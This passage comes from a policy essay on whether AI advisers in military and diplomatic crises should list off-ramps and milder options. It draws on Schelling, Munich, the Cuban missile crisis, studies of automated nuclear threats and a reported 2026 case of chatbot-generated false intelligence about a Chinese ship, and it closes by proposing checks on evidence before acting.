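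Good evidence supports the first part of their argument. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 households and found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined a case that supporters of disclosure used to cite, in which hospital admissions for food poisoning appeared to fall by about 20% after Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998. They found that an unrelated salmonella outbreak had probably produced most of that difference.

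The critique applies less well to a crisis. A person signing a mortgage faces an unfamiliar choice without expert help and would rather not spend time on it. A defence minister has staff, reads briefing papers every day and has a strong interest in avoiding a war. The minister also receives only one page, while a house buyer may receive a hundred.

But ministers are busier than house buyers, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about accumulation applies to governments too. If officials add a section on legal risk after one crisis and one on cyber risk after the next, the off-ramp could end up on page nine. A fixed page length would prevent this, because anyone adding a section would have to remove another.

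### What gives an alternative a chance

The best-supported measure is to show alternatives rarely, since alert fatigue appears across many hospitals and in ordinary work. A system could do this by keeping one page of alternatives for each crisis instead of adding an off-ramp to every answer.

Timing also seems to matter a lot. The minister should write down a first choice, and one reason it could be wrong, before seeing the adviser's recommendation. This takes about two minutes and combines the approach that worked for Buçinca and colleagues with the instruction to consider the opposite. But a minister who has written "send the frigates" may become attached to the idea, so the note should stay private until the discussion is over.

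It probably also helps if the alternative has a real supporter, although the evidence comes mostly from small groups in laboratories. The foreign minister is the natural choice to support the milder option in the strait, having to confirm the offer anyway. If nobody in the cabinet would speak for it, the adviser may have chosen a poor alternative, and the reviewer should ask for another.

The alternative should also be ready to use. McKenzie's staff had months to prepare the strike on Soleimani, so Trump could choose it from a slide and expect it to happen. A milder option described in one sentence lacks that preparation. The adviser should attach a draft of the message to Corvia, the name of the neutral ship and the order that stops the patrols, so that the minister can approve the milder option as quickly as the frigate option.

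Finally, the minister should have to explain the choice to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions: people must know before deciding that they will have to explain how they reached the decision, to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. The defence minister should therefore not explain rejecting the milder option to a prime minister who has been demanding action all morning. A retired judge or diplomat with the right clearance would be better, if one is available before 18:00.

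## When an off-ramp may do harm or be no help

The requirement covers every crisis recommendation, but in some crises an off-ramp could weaken a threat that would have worked, or reward the government that caused the crisis. In others it would come too late, or address a danger that does not exist.

### Burning one's own bridges

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a government might want to have no way out. He imagined an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy may keep advancing because it expects the army to retreat across the bridge eventually. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight, and the enemy must decide whether to attack soldiers who cannot leave. An AI adviser that always lists a way to retreat might seem to undo this kind of commitment.

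But an army that burns the bridge behind it cuts off only its own retreat. Schelling quoted Xenophon, a Greek commander who was glad to have a ravine behind his own men, blocking their escape, but wanted the enemy to think it could retreat easily in any direction. The bridge-burning argument is therefore a reason not to give one's own side a de-escalatory option, but not a reason to deny the adversary an off-ramp.

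Schelling also thought that a threat needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops an intruder only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. When an AI adviser writes down what the government will do if the adversary complies, it is supplying that assurance, which is part of the threat.

Listing a milder option conflicts with making a public commitment, but the conflict is manageable. Suppose Arden's prime minister plans to announce on television that the frigates will stay in the strait until the crew comes home. The speech works partly by making it politically impossible to send the frigates back to port. The adviser should still list that option beforehand, so that ministers know what they are giving up. Listing it need not weaken the speech, because Corvia does not see the adviser's page. A leak could make Corvia doubt the speech, which is a good reason to limit who reads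 the page.

### Threats that a machine carries out

A government can rule out retreat more thoroughly by handing the decision to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system might likewise force the other side to back down, because the prospect of a ruinous nuclear attack would not stop the system from launching.

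They tested this in September 2023 on 800 people in Britain, who imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. About half then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. The rest read that an AI system would launch automatically.

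The automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat that left the decision to Putin. It also made people more cautious. Under the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9% when the decision was Putin's.

Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. This time the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant. They also ran a version with 117 members of parliament, and they call the evidence across all three studies "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states the result more firmly, saying that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz find this alarming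 and do not recommend such systems.

Giving up control probably strengthens a threat somewhat, at least as measured by a questionnaire. But in every version of the scenario, NATO could avoid the attack by keeping its missiles and aircraft out of Estonia. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about threats that leave the target no way out.

Automation can also weaken the assurance that a target who complies will not be attacked. A target has a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying. Suppose automation raises the risk of an attack on those who cross the line from 40% to 52%, but false alarms also raise the risk for those who stay behind it from 2% to 14%. Complying lowers the risk by 38 points with or without automation, so automation has made an attack more likely without giving the target any more reason to comply. Members of the public in the experiments thought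 that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

A government with such a system has to be offered an off-ramp before its sensors detect a missile, because afterward there may be nobody at the controls to accept it.

### An opponent who waits for the exit

An opponent that expects an off-ramp may refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a government tells a rival to withdraw its troops from a border town. Full compliance is worth 10 to the government, an off-ramp in which both sides withdraw is worth 4, and war is worth −100.

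Suppose that without an exit, there is an 80% chance that the rival complies, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance of war, which is worth −100. The demand is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If an exit is offered, the rival always takes the settlement, which is worth 4, instead of complying in full. Offering the exit is much better, even though it replaces a likely victory with a certain compromise.

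Offering an exit is the worse policy when war is unlikely. If *p* is the chance of war without an exit, the two policies are equally good when 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 4, which gives *p* = 6/110, or about 5.5%. At a 2% chance of war, the bare demand is worth 7.8 and offering the exit is worth only 4.

The calculation assumes that the rival always takes the exit. Offering one can still be worthwhile even if it fails fairly often. If a demand alone carries a 20% chance of war, adding an exit is better as long as the chance of war with it is below about 15%. Telling a 2% risk from a 6% one is a more serious difficulty. Models tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, so an AI adviser may recommend offering an exit in crises where a demand alone would have done better.

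However, the government can keep a listed exit in reserve, as Kennedy did with the Turkish missiles for a week in 1962. If the government in the example can demand full compliance and offer the exit only after the rival refuses, it gets 10 in 80% of cases and 4 in the rest. The average is 8.8, which is better than under either of the other policies. This works only if some time passes between the refusal and the fighting, and if the rival does not guess that a better offer is coming.

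If a public rule required every recommendation to include an exit, a rival would know that one existed and could more easily guess its terms. If the government used a commercial model, the rival could describe the crisis to the same model and see what it proposed. This would give only a rough idea, because models' answers vary and the rival would not have the government's instructions or secret intelligence. Governments have always prepared fallback positions, and their rivals presumably assume so. The government therefore needs to protect the terms and its decision about whether to offer them.

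### When the exit pays the aggressor

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million German speakers lived. The leaders of Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Germany occupy the region. Czechoslovakia lost its main border fortifications along with the territory. German troops entered Prague in March 1939 almost without a fight, and by September Britain and France were at war with Germany anyway.

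The Munich agreement gave Hitler a way to avoid war, and for some months he took it, but it also seems to have encouraged him. In August 1939, shortly before he attacked Poland, he told his generals that he had seen his opponents at Munich and had a low opinion of them. Historians still argue over whether Britain, which used the extra year to build fighters and radar stations, gained more from the delay than Germany did.

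A critic of off-ramps could conclude that they invite more crises. In the border town example, offering exits would leave the government worse off only if it made crises more than 3.7 times as frequent. This assumes that full compliance leaves the government with what it had before the crisis. The government then loses 6 in each crisis that ends through the exit. It loses 22 on average in each crisis without an exit, because a 20% chance of war lowers its expected payoff from 10 to −12. If the chance of war is 10%, the threshold falls to 1.8 times.

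This calculation understates the harm of Munich, because the settlement also strengthened Germany for the next crisis. To tell such an off-ramp from a better one, it helps to ask what the adversary would gain compared with its position before the crisis, and whether that gain would make its next threat more dangerous.

If Corvia hands over Arden's sailors and tells its story about a rescue, it ends up with nothing it lacked before the seizure. Germany gained land, factories and an undefended neighbour. Khrushchev's case falls in between, because he won concessions but gave up the weapons that had caused the crisis. A rule against any gain for the side that started the trouble would have ruled out the 1962 settlement. The adviser should report the gain and leave officials to judge it.

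Some leaders want the war. Hitler reportedly complained after the Munich agreement that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague. An adviser required to produce an off-ramp for such a leader may keep making the offer more generous without finding one he will accept for long. The adviser should use the "none found" entry in such cases.

### When somebody else pays

Czechoslovakia had no seat at the 1938 Munich conference, and Britain and France told its government to accept the terms or fight Germany without their help. An off-ramp like this tempts the officials who offer it because another country suffers the losses, and an AI adviser that counts only its own government's losses will rate it too highly.

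Cuba and Turkey also had no say in the 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, but they lost far less. The Turkish government valued the Jupiter missiles as a sign of American commitment, and the United States did not tell it about the bargain to remove them. Cuba lost weapons it had agreed to accept for its defence.

Ignoring a third party can be a practical mistake as well as an unfair one. Fidel Castro learned of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis from a news report and was furious. He refused to let United Nations inspectors onto the island, so the Americans had to count the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships. Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba depended on United Nations arrangements, so Castro's refusal gave Washington grounds to treat the pledge as incomplete, and Khrushchev got a weaker promise than he had accepted.

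The adviser could cover this in a short note under each off-ramp. In the freighter example, it might write, "The island's government would lose missiles it was promised. Nobody has asked it, and it could refuse an inspection in port." The note would not settle whether the bargain was fair, but an official who accepted the bargain would at least know who stood to lose.

### Decisions in minutes

A page of advice doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet by mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. According to the Navy's investigation, the battle watch captain did not order the ship to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Everyone involved would have wanted to stop firing at their own aircraft without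 an adviser suggesting it, but they needed to understand what was happening and have somebody give the order.

Nuclear warnings leave little more time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide after sensors detect it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that hypersonic and stealthy weapons shorten the time further. An off-ramp for the adversary is useless whether or not the warning is real. If the missiles are real, the attack has already begun, and if the warning is false, like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983, there is no attack to stop. The de-escalatory option, waiting for confirmation, is useful in both cases. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after waiting.

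Off-ramps can work quickly if someone prepares them in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. During the fall, a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. Because the mechanism was already in place, nobody had to propose the pause or argue for it. But the exchange had the authority to stop both buyers and sellers, and nobody has that kind of authority over two navies.

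Rival governments have to arrange a pause together. Khrushchev's private letter of October 26, 1962, took many hours to reach Kennedy, and the following year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype link between their capitals. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules and signals for ships and aircraft that met at close range, so that a captain could show peaceful intentions without asking anyone to draft a message.

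An AI adviser could help prepare similar measures, and the amount of detail would depend on the time available. These examples for the strait are invented:

| Time to decide | What the adviser prepares | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A rule that crews have practised | "If a Corvian boat comes too close, turn away and sound five short blasts." |
| Minutes | One card with an action, a message and a named person | "If we hear of shots, both frigates pull back two miles. The duty admiral calls Corvia's coastguard." |
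| Hours | The full page | The offer to hand the crew to a neutral ship |

Exits prepared in advance can't draw on details that emerge only during a crisis. The rescue story for Gull Island depends on the engine trouble that the patrol boat reported that morning, so nobody could have written it a month earlier. A card written for any crisis may not suit the actual one very well, and it can also go out of date, as Germany's plan for an eastern attack did before 1914. The safest things to prepare change slowly, such as the telephone number, the signal and the authority to order a pause. Crews and officials then need to practise using them.

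The duties should still apply to decisions made in minutes, but the adviser has to do the work beforehand. It should not delay an urgent warning to compose an off-ramp. Once the immediate danger has passed, it can write the full page for the decisions that follow.

### The Chinese ship

The adviser could have enough time and still write its four entries about something false. In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report, as CNN revealed that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

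According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Before circulating this conclusion, the analyst had AI write it up in the usual format for intelligence reports, which commanders are used to trusting.

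Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

The close look may have depended on the judgment of a few people. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that CNN found no single standard for checking AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, where different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

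The government has said little in public. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the case but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the incident. The public account still rests mainly on CNN's four anonymous sources.

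In Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), the Fudan University scholar Shen Yi blamed putting speed ahead of verification. The article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which had an obvious interest in the story, but the criticism fits what CNN described.

### Which duties would have helped

Suppose an AI crisis adviser had received the false report and recommended boarding the ship, with all four additions. The off-ramp would probably have been a private offer to let the ship turn back. Beijing would have denied that the parts existed. But it would presumably have done the same if the parts had been on board, so Washington would have learned very little from the denial.

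A list of foreclosed options would have shown that an armed boarding of a Chinese ship cannot be undone. That might have led a careful commander to ask how good the evidence was. A forecast of China's response could have prompted the same question if it covered a boarding that found nothing.

The de-escalatory option, following the ship to an inspection in port, had the best chance of helping because it would have gained time and tested the report. When an adviser can choose between several milder options, it should favour one that would show whether the government is wrong.

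The additions could also have made matters worse. The analyst's second use of AI made a mistake look like a finished intelligence report. An adviser that added a page of options and percentages would have made the mistake look even better examined. A commander might then have spent the last hour debating whether China was 15% or 25% likely to retaliate instead of addressing the important question of what was in the hold.

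### Checking the evidence first

A check on the evidence should therefore come before the four duties. Suppose, hypothetically, that boarding the ship is worth 20 more than letting it pass if the report is true, and 50 less if it is false. Boarding is then worthwhile only if the report is at least 71% likely to be true (50 ÷ 70). If the report is 90% likely to be true, boarding is worth 13 on average. That rises to 17 if officials first run a check that exposes four in five false reports and never rejects a true one, and board only if the report passes. At 60%, boarding is worth −8 without the check and 8 with it. The check adds more to the value of boarding when the report is less reliable, and an adviser that treats every report as certain cannot account for this.

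The check needs to cover what officials already know as well as what a chatbot has told them. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's written warning and that its systems did not share information properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

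Each recommendation could open with a short statement of the fact it depends on most. The statement would give the fact's original source, any use of AI between that source and the recommendation, the name of the person who checked the original, and the quickest way to find out if the fact is wrong. The adviser can draft the statement but should not be the only checker, because it may repeat a mistake or have no access to the original documents. Software should attach the record of AI use automatically, since an analyst in a hurry may leave it out.

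Checking whether a report is true takes time, and demanding certainty would also be a mistake. Kennedy's advisers could spend their week debating what to do because they had photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. Most governments will have weaker evidence. If a decision cannot wait for the check, officials should give more weight to the action that would do the least damage if the report is false.

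The opening lines for the Chinese ship might have read, "A chatbot identified this cargo from the manifest and intercepts. Nobody has checked its answer against the originals. An analyst could do so in an hour." A commander who read that would have had good reason to order the check before the aircraft took off.
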